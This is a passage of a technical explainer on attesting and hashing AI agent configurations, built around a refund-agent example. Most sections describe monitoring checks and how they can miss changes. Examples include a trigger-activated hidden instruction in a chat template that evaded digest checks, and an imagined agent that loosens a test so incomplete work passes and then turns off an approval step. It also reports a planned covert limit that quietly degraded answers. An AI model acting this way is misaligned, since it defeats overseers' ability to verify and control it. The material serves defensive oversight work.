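# Platform attestation of AI agent configurations: how it works and what it asks you to trust

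## Agents, hosting platforms and remote attestation

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks. The model reads a request, picks an action such as looking up an order or sending a payment, receives the result and picks the next action. What the agent does depends on its configuration, which is everything people set in advance: the model version, the written instructions, the tools, the safety checks, the settings for generating text and the code that joins these parts. Many agents run on the machines of a hosting platform, a company that rents out computing power to run them. The person or organisation that sets up an agent is its operator. Customers, business partners and inspectors usually have to take the operator's word for how the agent is configured.

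Platform attestation is a way to check claims about an agent's configuration. The hosting platform, or the hardware inside its machines, measures the configuration in use and signs a statement of the result. The idea comes from remote attestation, a branch of computer security that studies how to find out over a network what software another machine is running.

### The refund agent and its configuration

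Suppose an online shop uses an agent to answer refund requests. The shop has pinned the model to one dated version, so the agent does not change when the model's maker releases a new one. In the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before any customer's message, the shop tells the agent to refund at most 100 dollars per order and to pass larger claims to staff. The agent can call two tools, which are functions outside the model. One looks up an order in the shop's records, and the other sends a refund through a payment company. A guardrail, a check that runs outside the model, blocks any refund to a card other than the one that paid for the order.

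A change to any part can change what the agent does.

- A different model may read the same instructions differently. Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, ran the same attacks on agents built on five models, and some models refused what others carried out.
- An edit to the system prompt changes the rules that the model tries to follow. In May 2025 somebody got round the review process at the AI company xAI and edited the prompt of its chatbot Grok, which then kept bringing up "white genocide", according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.
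- The tools fix what the agent is able to do, and their number affects how well it works. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) lists a case in which a cut from fifteen tools to two, with the model unchanged, raised an agent's success rate from 80% to 100%.
- A guardrail stops some actions after the model has chosen them. When Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, put a reviewer in front of agents in a simulated bank, the share of cases with a rule violation fell from 9.6% to 6.4%.
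- Sampling settings govern how much chance enters into the choice of each word and, in many products, how long the model reasons first; less reasoning gives faster and often poorer answers.
- The joining code decides what the model gets to see and when, so a fault there can make an agent lose track of its own work.

Three of these parts went wrong in one product in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about the company's coding agent to a lower default for reasoning effort, a bug that discarded the model's earlier reasoning on every turn, and a new line in the system prompt that limited the length of its answers. One of the company's tests showed a 3% drop from the prompt change. The service that runs the models was unaffected, so knowing the exact model version would not have helped a user find out why the agent had got worse.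 Anthropic's engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the reasoning bug.

Researchers disagree about how much such changes matter in general. They often call everything around the model the harness, and *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* cites gaps of 34 to nearly 48 percentage points between two harnesses on the same model. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three widely used harnesses, repeated the runs, and found that switching harnesses changed about as many results as rerunning the same one. The exceptions depended on the model. One harness trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model and led by 14 with another. *Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026), which varied the parts separately on a data-analysis task, likewise found a harness effect for only one of two model families, though it reports clear gains from newer models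 and better prompts. Liu and Han's comparison is the more careful one because they repeated their runs, but they measured whether agents finish tasks such as software repairs, which is a different question from whether an agent keeps to a refund limit. It is hard to know in advance which part of a configuration a check could safely ignore.

### The parties

| Party | For the refund agent | What it controls |
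|---|---|---|
| Operator | The shop | The prompt, the guardrail, the joining code, the choice of model and tools |
| Hosting platform | A cloud company | The machines, their system software, the separation between customers |
| Model provider | The AI company that trained the model | The model itself and, often, the service that runs it |
| Tool providers | The payment company and the supplier of the order database | What happens when the agent calls a tool |
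| Relying party | A customer, a partner's agent or an evaluator | Only its own decision whether to act on what the agent says or does |

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono et al., 2025) describes a similar set of parties and points out that the components that jointly govern an agent's behaviour rarely all belong to one party. One company may also have two roles, as Anthropic does when it hosts agents built on its own models.

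The platform is well placed to report on an agent because the operator often gives it the agent's configuration. Anthropic's developer page *Define your agent* describes an agent as a stored, numbered configuration of model, system prompt, tools and other add-ons, and Google's *Building Managed Agents* describes a similar arrangement. The declared configuration is what the operator says the agent has. The running configuration is what is in use when the agent answers or acts, and it can differ from the declared one even when nobody is cheating. On Anthropic's platform, a developer can replace the model, prompt or tools for a single session without changing the stored agent. On Amazon's platform, according to AWS's *AgentCore Runtime versioning and endpoints*, every update creates a new version that can't be changed afterwards, but the agent's default address automatically switches to the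 newest version, so a partner who reviewed version 3 on Monday may reach version 4 at the same address on Tuesday.

AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* recommends placing guardrails on a gateway, a checkpoint in front of the agent, and warns that a caller who can reach the agent directly bypasses all of them. It also makes the operator responsible for the agent's code and the software it depends on, while Amazon is responsible for isolating the machines. A platform can therefore secure the parts it is responsible for without having inspected the operator's code or dependencies.

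### Who wants to know

A customer of the shop hands over an order history and perhaps card details, and may want to know that the agent has no third tool that copies them elsewhere. A business partner has money at stake. Suppose the shop sells through a marketplace whose own agent reimburses the shop for refunds on request. The marketplace's agent can check that a request comes from the shop's refund agent, but the refund agent's credentials stay the same when somebody swaps the model, a tool or the prompt behind them. In Nguyen and Husain's simulation of eight organisations whose agents deal with one another, every model swap got through before they added a check on the running model, and none did afterwards.

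An evaluator worries instead that the deployed agent is not the one that was tested. Huyut ran four models in five harnesses each, on 156 cases in the simulated bank. One model handled 93.6% of cases correctly with the reviewer in place, the best of the four, but 82.1% when it had to search for the bank's rules instead of having them in its prompt, the worst of the four. Huyut acknowledges that the differences between neighbouring models are small enough to be partly luck, but a good score in one harness does not carry over to another. Regulation makes the problem more serious. In *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, Sokolov (2026) considers an operator that is legally required to run a particular audited model and states that it does. The operator's own logs cannot establish whether that is true, because they come from the software in question.

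### Hashes, signatures and nonces

Attestation depends on three cryptographic tools. The first, a hash function, turns a file of any size into a short, fixed-length string called a digest. The widely used function SHA-256 produces a 256-bit digest, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same digest, but changing 100 to 1,000 in the refund agent's prompt gives a digest that looks unrelated to the old one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same digest. A digest used to identify a piece of software or data is called a measurement. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) explains that someone who sees only the digest of a secret program learns that something with this digest is running, but learns nothing about what it does.

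A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and gives out the public one. Anyone who has the public key can check that a signature matches the exact message and that somebody holding the private key made it. They can't check whether the message is true this way, so if the shop signs a false statement about its prompt, the signature will still be valid.

A report's signature also remains valid after the configuration changes, so the shop could run the approved configuration on Monday, collect a report, switch to another configuration on Tuesday and keep showing Monday's report. To prevent this, the party asking for a report first sends a nonce, a fresh random number, which the signer must include in what it signs. That party can then reject Monday's report because it lacks the new number.

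### Remote attestation step by step

The standard vocabulary comes from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, published it in January 2023. The document defines roles and the messages between them but does not specify the exact formats. Two of the roles act in advance. An endorser, typically the hardware maker, vouches for the measuring device and its signing key. A reference value provider supplies the digests that the measurements should match. For ordinary software, this provider is typically the vendor; for the refund agent, it could be the shop or an evaluator who tested one configuration and published its digest.

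If the marketplace wants to check the refund agent before it pays, the exchange runs as follows.

1. The verifier, the party or program that will judge the report, sends a nonce to the attester, which here is the platform's machine with the agent on it.
2. A protected part of the attester measures the agent's configuration.
3. The attester signs the measurements together with the nonce. The signed package is the evidence.
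4. The verifier checks the signature with the help of the endorser's statement, checks that the nonce is the one it sent, and compares the measurements with the reference values.
5. The verifier signs its verdict, the attestation result.
6. The relying party, the marketplace, reads the verdict and decides by its own rules whether to pay.

Attestation depends mostly on step 2. Birkholz and colleagues require the part that measures to be separate from the part it measures, so that the agent's software cannot forge evidence about itself. They allow anything from ordinary separation between programs on one operating system to chips that resist physical tampering, and the evidence is only as strong as that separation.

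The messages can travel by two routes. In the "passport" model, the attester obtains a verdict from a verifier once and shows it to whoever asks. In the "background-check" model, the attester gives its evidence to the relying party, which passes it to a verifier and waits for the answer. The passport model saves work when many partners ask, but the verdict they receive is older. Both models leave some delay after the signature, during which the configuration can change. A nonce shows only that the evidence was signed after the request, and the measurement it contains may date from when the machine started.

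Sokolov tested the exchange on a small scale, using a software imitation of a Trusted Platform Module, a chip that stores measurements and signs them on request. The verifier accepted a report with the expected model measurement and a fresh nonce. When the model measurement was different, the signature was still valid, but the verifier flagged the mismatch. It also rejected an old report sent in answer to a new nonce. The trial shows that the steps work together, but it used a stand-in value for the model measurement, ran no real agent, and did not test how well real hardware would resist an attacker.

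The hardware usually proposed for the job is the trusted execution environment, or TEE, an area that the processor isolates so that the operating system, other customers' programs and even the machine's owner cannot read or alter what runs inside. The hardware measures the software as it loads and, on request, signs a report of those measurements with a key tied to the chip. Some TEEs, such as Intel's SGX, protect a single program. Others, such as AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that can run an agent alongside other software. Omega, built by Bodea and colleagues, runs agents inside such a virtual machine and lets a user send a nonce and get a report back. They assume that the hardware works correctly, and they do not defend against physical attacks or side channels, which leak information through things like timing.

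### The claim

Whatever the hardware, the marketplace ends up with a statement of this form:

> Platform P says that agent A ran the configuration with digest d at time t, in reply to nonce n.

Here d = H(c), where c is the configuration and H is the hash function. P's signature covers A, d, t and n together. The marketplace, or a verifier acting for it, can check that the signature is valid under P's public key, that n is the number it sent, that t is recent enough and that d equals the reference value.

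A statement can pass all four checks and still mislead, so a relying party has to ask who made the measurement, what it covers and who could have falsified the result. RFC 9334 lets one party fill several roles, and if a platform measures, verifies and reports, the relying party has to trust it at each step. If the shop's own code computed d and the platform only signed it, the marketplace is still relying on the shop's word. The value d may also cover the prompt and the guardrail but omit the payment company's tool, or a setting that somebody changed for one session. Someone could falsify the result by altering the configuration after the measurement, obtaining the signing key or controlling the machine on which all this took place.

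## What self-reported configuration records can and cannot show

Most of what outsiders know about working agents comes from operators' own descriptions, which operators can write without the platform's help. A self-reported record is a statement or log about an agent made by its operator or by the agent's own software. Some are plain text that anyone at the company can edit. Others use the same hashes and signatures as attestation, so a reader can easily mistake them for proof of what was running.

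### From a published prompt to a hash-linked log

The simplest record is a published system prompt. xAI keeps prompts for its chatbot Grok in a public folder on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. The refund shop could do the same. Readers would then know which prompt the shop had posted, but not whether the agent was using it.

An agent card is a short file, meant mainly for other agents, that lists an agent's name, address and abilities. The shop's card would mention order lookups and refunds. The card doesn't describe the configuration behind those abilities, so the shop could replace the model or double the refund limit without changing the card.

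As an agent works, its software might log the time, order number, amount and model version for each refund. Operators can alter the logs they control, as Emirdag (2026) points out in *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT*, a proposal to the IETF for a standard log format. Signatures help detect changes made by anyone else. If the shop signs every entry and an intruder changes a 900-dollar refund to 90, the signature on that entry no longer matches. But the intruder can still delete the whole entry without invalidating the other signatures.

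Hash links make such a deletion visible. In Emirdag's format, each entry has contents rᵢ and a time tᵢ, the agent has an identifier a, and the shop computes two values:

> dᵢ = H(rᵢ)
>
> hᵢ = H(dᵢ ‖ hᵢ₋₁ ‖ tᵢ ‖ a)

H is SHA-256, and ‖ joins values into a single string. Entries are numbered from 0, and entry 0 uses a row of zeros in place of an earlier link. Since every link depends on the one before it, a change to entry 40 changes h₄₀ and every later link. A reader recomputes the digests and links, checks the signatures and looks for gaps in the numbering.

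But the shop has the signing key. It can change entry 40, recompute all the later links and sign everything again, and the new log will pass every check. Only a reader who had kept one of the old links would notice. Emirdag therefore wants an independent custodian to hold the log. The custodian refuses entries that arrive out of order or more than 300 seconds after the shop's software captured them, and it returns a signed receipt with the link and number of each entry it accepts. Emirdag calls the guarantees "void" if one company is both operator and custodian, and concedes that two companies could still fabricate entries together.

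| Record | Who writes it | Who signs it | Tampering that a reader can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published system prompt | The operator | Usually nobody | None, unless someone kept an earlier copy |
| Agent card | The operator | Nobody or the operator | If signed, changes by anyone without the key |
| Operator's log | The operator's software | Nobody | None |
| Signed log | The operator's software | The operator | Changes to an entry by anyone without the key |
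| Signed, hash-linked log | The operator's software | The operator | Also missing, added or reordered entries, except at the end; rewriting by the operator only if the reader kept an old link |

### What a signature leaves open

*Composing Application-Layer Action Evidence with Remote Attestation Procedures* (Sokolov, August 2026), an IETF draft, covers signed records of single actions by an agent, such as a payment. The same software performs the action and writes the record, so every field is an assertion by the software whose integrity is in question. Sokolov calls this the "standard self-report limitation", and stronger cryptography doesn't remove it. The signature shows which key signed the record, but not what program was using that key.

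In the refund agent's case, the shop could switch to a cheaper model and keep the same signing key. The new setup would still sign entries, and it could keep naming the old model in each one. Emirdag's format has a required field for the model and framework versions, but the operator fills it in, and the field has no place for the system prompt or the guardrail. The operator can also log a configuration change as a separate action, but it chooses whether to do so.

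The same doubt applies to results. Sokolov notes that a record of success remains a claim unless somebody can observe the effect independently, so a marketplace that reads "refund completed" should check with the payment company. The draft proposes to tie each record to signed evidence about the machine that produced it. Sokolov acknowledges that combining the two kinds of evidence "does not dissolve trust assumptions; it relocates them". A reader could learn what state the platform was in around the time of the refund, but would still have to trust the software that recorded the refund to know whether it went through.

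### Five ways a record can fail

A record can be false from the start. The shop could declare one model and run another, as could a company that sells access to models. The shop could also publish a prompt with a limit of 100 dollars while the agent uses one that allows 1,000. None of the five kinds of record would reveal the mismatch.

A record can be accurate but incomplete. The shop might publish the real prompt and name the two tools for orders and refunds, but leave out a third tool that copies order histories to an advertiser. Logs have a similar weakness. Emirdag suggests that gaps in the numbering would expose a corrupted logging program that suppresses entries, but this works only if the entries were numbered before they were suppressed. If the program never records a refund, the next refund it records gets the next number, and no gap appears.

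A self-reported record can become outdated by accident. If the shop raises its limit to 300 dollars for the holidays and forgets to update the page with the prompt, a partner who reads the page in December sees November's configuration. Attestation can fail in the same way. An open-source verifier that Sokolov tried did not compare nonces, so it could have accepted an old report as current.

If a customer disputes a refund made on 14 June, the shop could hand over a log that stops on 13 June. All its signatures and links would be valid, because the log contains no later entry that points back to the missing ones. As Sokolov says, a hash chain alone does not prevent someone from cutting a log short in this way.

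It also does not prevent the shop from showing different versions to different readers. The shop could keep two logs that share their first 40 entries and then differ. The marketplace's log would leave out every refund above the limit, and the tax office's log would include them all. Each log is consistent, so the deception is discovered only if the two readers compare what they received. A custodian's receipts would help with this problem and with the shortened log, and public transparency logs serve the same purpose for statements about software. But a custodian stores what the shop sends and cannot tell whether an entry is false or a tool is missing.

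### Changes that users could not see

Several well-documented cases involve products with millions of users, and in most of them nobody set out to deceive. Someone edited Grok's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, according to an xAI statement quoted by VentureBeat. The edit affected the bot that replies to posts on the social network X, where people could see the odd answers but not the edit. Engadget notes that xAI had already blamed an unauthorised change for another controversy over Grok's answers in February. After the May edit, the company promised to publish its prompts from then on so that the public could review every change.

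The published prompts soon proved unreliable. In July 2025 Grok produced antisemitic posts, and xAI blamed prompt text that included a line telling Grok not to be afraid to offend people who are politically correct. The software developer Simon Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this line was absent from the history of the published prompts, which he attributed to xAI's practice of updating the public copy by hand. GitHub's version history is a hash-linked log, in which each version contains the digest of its predecessor, but these links can't reveal a prompt that xAI never posted. Still, the public folder made it possible to spot the discrepancy.

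In the late summer of 2025, users of Anthropic's models got worse answers although the model names in their requests had not changed. A customer's log entry of "Claude Sonnet 4" would have been correct but would not have revealed the problem. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), dates one bug in Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September, with a growing effect from 29 August. Another bug affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) counts three bugs in total and reports that 16% of requests to Sonnet 4 were affected in the worst hour. Anthropic said that it never lowers quality on purpose because of demand, which may well be true, but customers had only the company's word for it.

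Something similar happened with Anthropic's coding agent in the spring of 2026. On 4 March, Anthropic told users in the product that the default reasoning effort was lower. Its account mentions no such notice for the bug that discarded earlier reasoning from 26 March to 10 April, or for the prompt line of 16 April that shortened answers. Each change reached a different share of users at a different time, so the complaints at first looked like ordinary variation. Anthropic's staff had trouble reproducing the bug. Many used a test version of the product, and an unrelated change in how the product displayed reasoning hid the bug in most sessions. An operator in that position can describe its agent in good faith and still be wrong about what customers are running.

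The June 2026 release of Claude Fable 5 is different because Anthropic planned the invisible change. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes a paragraph in the 319-page document released with the model. Under the policy described there, when Fable 5 detected requests for help with building advanced AI models, hidden measures would make its answers less useful without notifying the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers and developers protested within hours, and the company apologised and agreed to make the limits visible. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be robust, which takes time, whereas an invisible one can be narrower and ready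 sooner.

Anthropic had disclosed the policy, but users could not learn whether it had affected a particular answer. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* makes the wider point that a company can change a model's behaviour at the moment of answering, for a small group or even one person, and quickly undo the change, all without altering the model's published principles. Under Anthropic's principles, Claude should be open about any way in which it falls short of full help, and the hidden limits worked against that. Such a measure may be inactive in almost every session, so a sample of ordinary requests would probably miss it. A declaration that listed only the model and the standing prompt would also omit it.

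### A comparison with software provenance

Software distributors have faced the same problem for longer. A developer who downloads a package wants to know that it came from the published source code and that nobody tampered with it on the way. Developers can check this using provenance, a record of where, how and from what source a package was built. The SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) specification grades provenance by how hard it is to forge.

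| Level | What the level requires | Counterpart for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Build L1 | Provenance exists | The shop's own description or log |
| Build L2 | A hosted build platform generates and signs the provenance | The platform signs a statement, but the shop's code may be able to reach the signing credentials |
| Build L3 | The platform also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key out of their reach | The platform measures the configuration and signs from a place that the shop's code cannot reach |

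The reasons for the grading also apply to attestation, although provenance describes how somebody made a program and attestation describes what a machine is running. SLSA's *Build* says that provenance at L1 can prevent mistakes but is "trivial to bypass or forge", which is also a fair description of an unsigned configuration record. The benefit of moving from L2 to L3 is less obvious, but an attack in May 2026 showed why it matters.

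On 11 May attackers published 84 malicious files across 42 packages of TanStack, a widely used set of tools for building websites. According to SLSA (2026), they proposed a change to TanStack's code, and a badly configured workflow automatically ran the proposed code with the project's privileges. That code planted a poisoned file in a store that later builds would reuse. When TanStack's regular release process picked up the file, the attackers' code ran inside the build, read a short-lived credential from the machine's memory and used it to sign and publish the packages. The malicious packages came with valid provenance that correctly named the builder, the source repository and the release workflow. The malicious code was a worm, and it then spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral.

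Several reports described the provenance as L3. According to SLSA, the build service reached only L2, and an L3 platform would have blocked this route by preventing builds from sharing files and keeping the signing credential away from the code being built. A check that the package came from the expected builder would have passed. The release runs that published the packages had ended in failure, which might have given the attack away.

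For agents, SLSA L3 corresponds to the separation that RFC 9334 requires between the part that measures and the software it measures. According to SLSA, users at L2 still trust each developer who can influence the build, while users at L3 trust the platform. Even at L3, users may have to trust someone besides the platform. On GitHub, developers currently reach L3 by calling a shared workflow, so users also trust whoever controls that workflow.

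Isolation would not have stopped an attack that followed on 1 June. According to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, attackers took over the GitHub account of an employee at the software company Red Hat and added malicious code to several projects without review. The normal build process turned it into at least 32 packages, again with valid provenance. This time the platform built the packages from the source it was given and recorded that correctly, but the source contained the malicious code. If a shop employee had used a stolen password to raise the refund limit through the shop's usual release process, even a perfect platform would have measured the new prompt and signed a correct statement about it. The marketplace could detect the change only by comparing the digest with one it already trusted.

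### Logging duties

Some operators have to keep records by law. Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, with a degree of traceability that suits their purpose, and Article 19 requires the logs to be kept for at least six months. High-risk systems include AI for credit scoring but probably not a refund agent. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) compares the duties in both articles with those in ten other laws and standards.

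The Act has been in force since August 2024, but its parts start to apply at different times. The original text set 2 August 2026 as the date for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring and to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. An operator should check the amended text before relying on any of these dates.

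The refund shop is more likely to come under PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard. As Birkholz, Heldt and Steele summarise it, the standard calls for audit trails that nobody can alter, kept for twelve months with the latest three readily available. An April 2025 specification from the European standards body ETSI comes closest to calling for a configuration record. It calls for an audit log of changes to system prompts and other model configuration. xAI's investigators would have learned from such a log who changed what and when. None of the passages that Birkholz, Heldt and Steele compare calls for an outsider to confirm that the logged configuration is the one that ran, so an operator could satisfy them with self-reported records alone.

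### What self-reports are good for

Self-reports are easy to produce. The shop can post its prompt in a minute, with no special hardware and no cooperation from the platform, and a small operator may have no other option. In a self-report, the operator also states what it intends. If the shop meant to write a limit of 100 dollars but wrote 1,000, no one could detect the mistake from the platform's digest of the prompt.

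A signed declaration also makes it harder for the shop to deny what it said. Emirdag treats the operator as legally and contractually responsible for the agent's actions, and a marketplace that lost money because of a false declaration could use the signed copy as evidence in a claim. Forethought makes a similar case for public pledges by AI companies not to use hidden measures of the kind planned for Fable 5. Employees who saw a company break such a pledge would have good reason to speak out. Forethought considers this protection "rather weak" and wants outside verification to follow. Still, much of what the public knows about the failures at xAI and Anthropic comes from the companies' own accounts.

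Attestation also depends on self-reports, because the platform checks the running configuration against one the operator has declared. A description such as "a leading model with strict refund limits" is too vague for this comparison. The declaration must give the exact content of every part of the configuration, including the dated model version and the full text of the prompt.

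## How a platform checks an agent against its declared configuration in software

Once the refund shop has declared its full configuration, the platform can compare the digest of that declaration with the digest of the configuration it is running. The digests can differ even if the settings are the same, because the shop and the platform may write them differently.

### One exact byte form

Developers often store configurations as JSON, a text format that pairs names with values. JSON leaves a program free to write the same settings in many ways. These two lines, for instance, have the same meaning:

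```
{"refund_limit": 100.00, "currency": "USD"}
{ "currency":"USD", "refund_limit":1e2 }
```

A hash function works on bytes, so it gives the two lines unrelated digests. If the shop uploads the first line and the platform's database returns the second, the platform will report a change that nobody made. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) describes the same problem for agents' requests and adds that loose encoding can make it unclear what somebody authorised.

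The usual remedy is a canonical form, which is a single agreed way to write any given content. Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *RFC 8785*, define one for JSON. A program sorts the names, removes the spaces between elements, writes every number in one fixed way and encodes the result as UTF-8, the most common encoding for text. Both lines above then become:

```
{"currency":"USD","refund_limit":100}
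```

The rules change nothing else. Lists keep their order, so reversing the order of the shop's two tools produces a new digest. Text inside quotation marks keeps every space. An "é" stored as one character and an "é" stored as a plain e plus an accent look identical on screen but hash differently. Rundgren and colleagues also forbid repeating a name within an object. Without that rule, a file could set the refund limit to 100 and then to 1,000, and the hashing program might read one value while the agent used the other.

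A canonical form removes differences in notation but not in wording. Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger Judges Do Not See More*, tested a check that hashes each part of an agent over canonical JSON. When they paraphrased the system prompt or installed a minor update to a software library, the agent made the same decision on all 120 test tasks, but the check reported a mismatch every time. A mismatch shows that something changed, but a person still has to find out whether the change matters.

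### The refund agent's manifest

A manifest lists the parts of a configuration with a digest for each. The refund agent's could have eight components.

| No. | Component | What its text contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model | The provider's name and the dated model version |
| 2 | System prompt | The full text, including the limit of 100 dollars |
| 3 | Tools | The complete list, with the name, description, inputs and address of the order lookup and the refund tool |
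| 4 | Guardrail | A digest of its code, and its rule about cards |
| 5 | Sampling settings | The amount of chance in word choice, the reasoning effort, the maximum length of an answer |
| 6 | Joining code | A digest of the packaged program, including the code that assembles what the model reads |
| 7 | Memory | Whether the agent keeps notes between conversations, and which notes it starts with |
| 8 | Sub-agents | Other agents that it may hand work to, each with the digest of its own manifest; here, none |

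If the shop hashed the whole manifest at once, a partner would need to see all of it, including the prompt, to check the digest. A hash tree, or Merkle tree, avoids this. *VeriSBOM* (2026), which applies such trees to lists of software components, describes the construction. A program hashes each item to get a leaf, hashes the leaves in pairs, hashes those results in pairs, and so on until one digest, the root, remains.

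Let cᵢ be the canonical text of component i, and let sᵢ be a random number that belongs to it (the reason for it comes below). The platform computes:

> ℓᵢ = H(sᵢ ‖ cᵢ), for i = 1 to 8
>
> n₁₂ = H(ℓ₁ ‖ ℓ₂), and likewise n₃₄, n₅₆ and n₇₈
>
> n₁₋₄ = H(n₁₂ ‖ n₃₄) and n₅₋₈ = H(n₅₆ ‖ n₇₈)
>
> d = H(n₁₋₄ ‖ n₅₋₈)

The root d is the digest that the platform signs.

If the marketplace wants to see the tool list, the shop sends it the list c₃, the random number s₃ and the digests ℓ₄, n₁₂ and n₅₋₈. The marketplace then uses these to compute each digest on the path up the tree.

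1. It computes ℓ₃ = H(s₃ ‖ c₃).
2. It combines ℓ₃ with ℓ₄ to get n₃₄.
3. It combines n₁₂ with n₃₄ to get n₁₋₄.
4. It combines n₁₋₄ with n₅₋₈ and compares the result with the root that the platform signed.

If the two agree, the list is the one in the configuration. The marketplace has received only n₁₂ about the prompt, a digest made from two other digests. The method also scales well, since in a tree with about a thousand components, the shop would need to send ten digests along with the component it wanted to show.

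The tool list has to be a single component because the four steps prove that a component is in the tree without showing what else the tree contains. If the shop gave each tool its own leaf, it could show the marketplace the order lookup and refund tools and hide a third.

Suppose somebody changes 100 to 1000 in the prompt. This changes ℓ₂, and therefore n₁₂, n₁₋₄ and the root. The other 11 of the tree's 15 digests stay the same. The marketplace, which kept the old root as its reference value, sees that the new one doesn't match. The platform has all the leaves, so it can also tell that the change was in the prompt. Su and colleagues print a record of this kind for an agent whose prompt they altered. The digest of the prompt begins with c23ca1 in the declaration and f957c9 in the running agent, and the other five components match. In their main study, which covered 7,560 scored answers, every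 mismatch pointed to exactly the part they had changed.

### Salts and other ways to hide a component

A digest hides a text only from people who can't guess it, and much of a configuration is easy to guess. Suppose the shop took its prompt from a public template and filled in only the refund limit. The shop hands over ℓ₂ whenever it shows a partner which model it uses. If the leaves contained no random numbers, ℓ₂ would be a plain hash of the prompt. A curious partner with a laptop could then fill in the template with every limit from 1 to 10,000 dollars, hash each version and check for a match in a fraction of a second.

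The random number sᵢ, called a salt, prevents such guessing. It is 32 bytes long and different for each component, and the shop and the platform reveal it only together with the text. Someone who guesses the right prompt can't confirm it without also guessing the salt, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible values. *PCM* (2026), a protocol for messages between agents, protects the inputs to tool calls in the same way. Each record of a call contains a keyed hash of the inputs with a fresh 32-byte salt, and an agent can later open only the records that support a given claim.

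With a salted tree, the shop can reveal a component only in full or not at all, so it can't prove that its limit is at most 100 dollars without showing the whole prompt. It could move the limit into the guardrail's settings, which it may be more willing to publish. Code would then enforce the limit instead of the model.

Other methods can prove a fact about a text without revealing it. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) uses BBS+ signatures, which allow the holder of signed data to prove selected facts about it. An agent could show, for example, that it has a valid tool manifest without revealing which tools are in it. Companies might want this because competitors can learn from a full tool list which proprietary services an agent relies on. A proof takes about 14.7 milliseconds to make and 13.8 milliseconds to check, compared with 0.097 milliseconds to check an ordinary signature. This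 is much slower, but the delay is short compared with a model call that lasts seconds. In *Binding Agent ID* (2025), an agent's host proves that a local file of behavioural rules and security policies matches a digest on a public blockchain, without revealing the file. That step alone shows that the host has a matching file, but not that the agent is using it.

### Names that identify nothing and parts that go missing

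The model entry is the easiest one to leave vague. Providers often offer a model under both a dated name and a shorter alias, which they can point to a newer version at any time. The alias hashes to the same digest before and after the switch. Su and colleagues cite work by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who found that a commercial service's behaviour changed substantially within months under an unchanged name. The refund agent's manifest should therefore contain the dated name. Even then, if the model runs on the provider's machines, the platform hashes only the model's name and relies on the provider to keep that name accurate.

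Components missing from a manifest are harder to notice. Su and colleagues changed an agent's temperature, which controls how random its sampling is, from 0 to 0.7. A third of the outputs changed, but every digest still matched because their manifest didn't include temperature. They then added an instruction to the chat template, which combines the system prompt and the conversation into the single text that the model reads. This changed 77.5% of the outputs, and the check still passed.

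They also tested a more dangerous instruction, which takes effect only when a request contains a certain trigger. On the ordinary test tasks, the altered agent made the same decisions as the original. On requests with the trigger, about 81% of its answers were harmful when the instruction was in the system prompt, and 86% when it was in the chat template. The digest check caught the altered prompt but missed the altered template. Su and colleagues recommend hashing the template too, or hashing the final prompt after the software has filled in every template. The refund agent's final prompt might differ with every request because it includes the date or the customer's name, so the shop would do better to declare the template and the code that fills it in.

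*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) divides the software around a model into eight functions, including planning, context and memory, the limits on what the agent's programs can reach, and the rules on which actions need a person's approval. A declaration that covers only the model, prompt and tools leaves out most of these functions. If the refund agent's joining code drops the oldest messages from long conversations, it may drop the one in which a staff member refused a refund. If the agent passes difficult cases to a sub-agent, the sub-agent's prompt matters as much as the agent's own.

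Memory is the hardest part to check because it is meant to change. A note to approve everything a certain customer asks for works like a line in the prompt but doesn't change the prompt's digest. The shop can declare which notes the agent starts with and what may write new ones, and the platform can record each change. Gertler and colleagues also want changes during a run recorded because some agents now edit their own tools and settings. They imagine an agent making three edits that might each look harmless alone. It loosens a test so that incomplete work passes, gives a new tool permission to write files, then turns off that tool's approval step.

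Some settings have values that the operator never entered. On Anthropic's agent platform, if the shop doesn't specify a reasoning effort, the platform uses the model's default. If the shop later switches models without specifying an effort, the setting resets to the new model's default. Unless the shop has fixed the region where the model runs, the platform uses the account-wide setting at the time of each request. A hash of the file the shop uploaded would not cover these values, so the platform should fill in the defaults before hashing.

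### The Agent Identity Document

Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025), in *VET Your Agent*, worked out a declaration format called the Agent Identity Document, or AID. They describe an agent as a core, meaning the language model, together with a set T of tools. The document has a pair of entries for the core and for each tool, and its hash serves as the agent's name:

> AID = ((Core, V_Core), {(t, V_t) for each tool t in T})
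>
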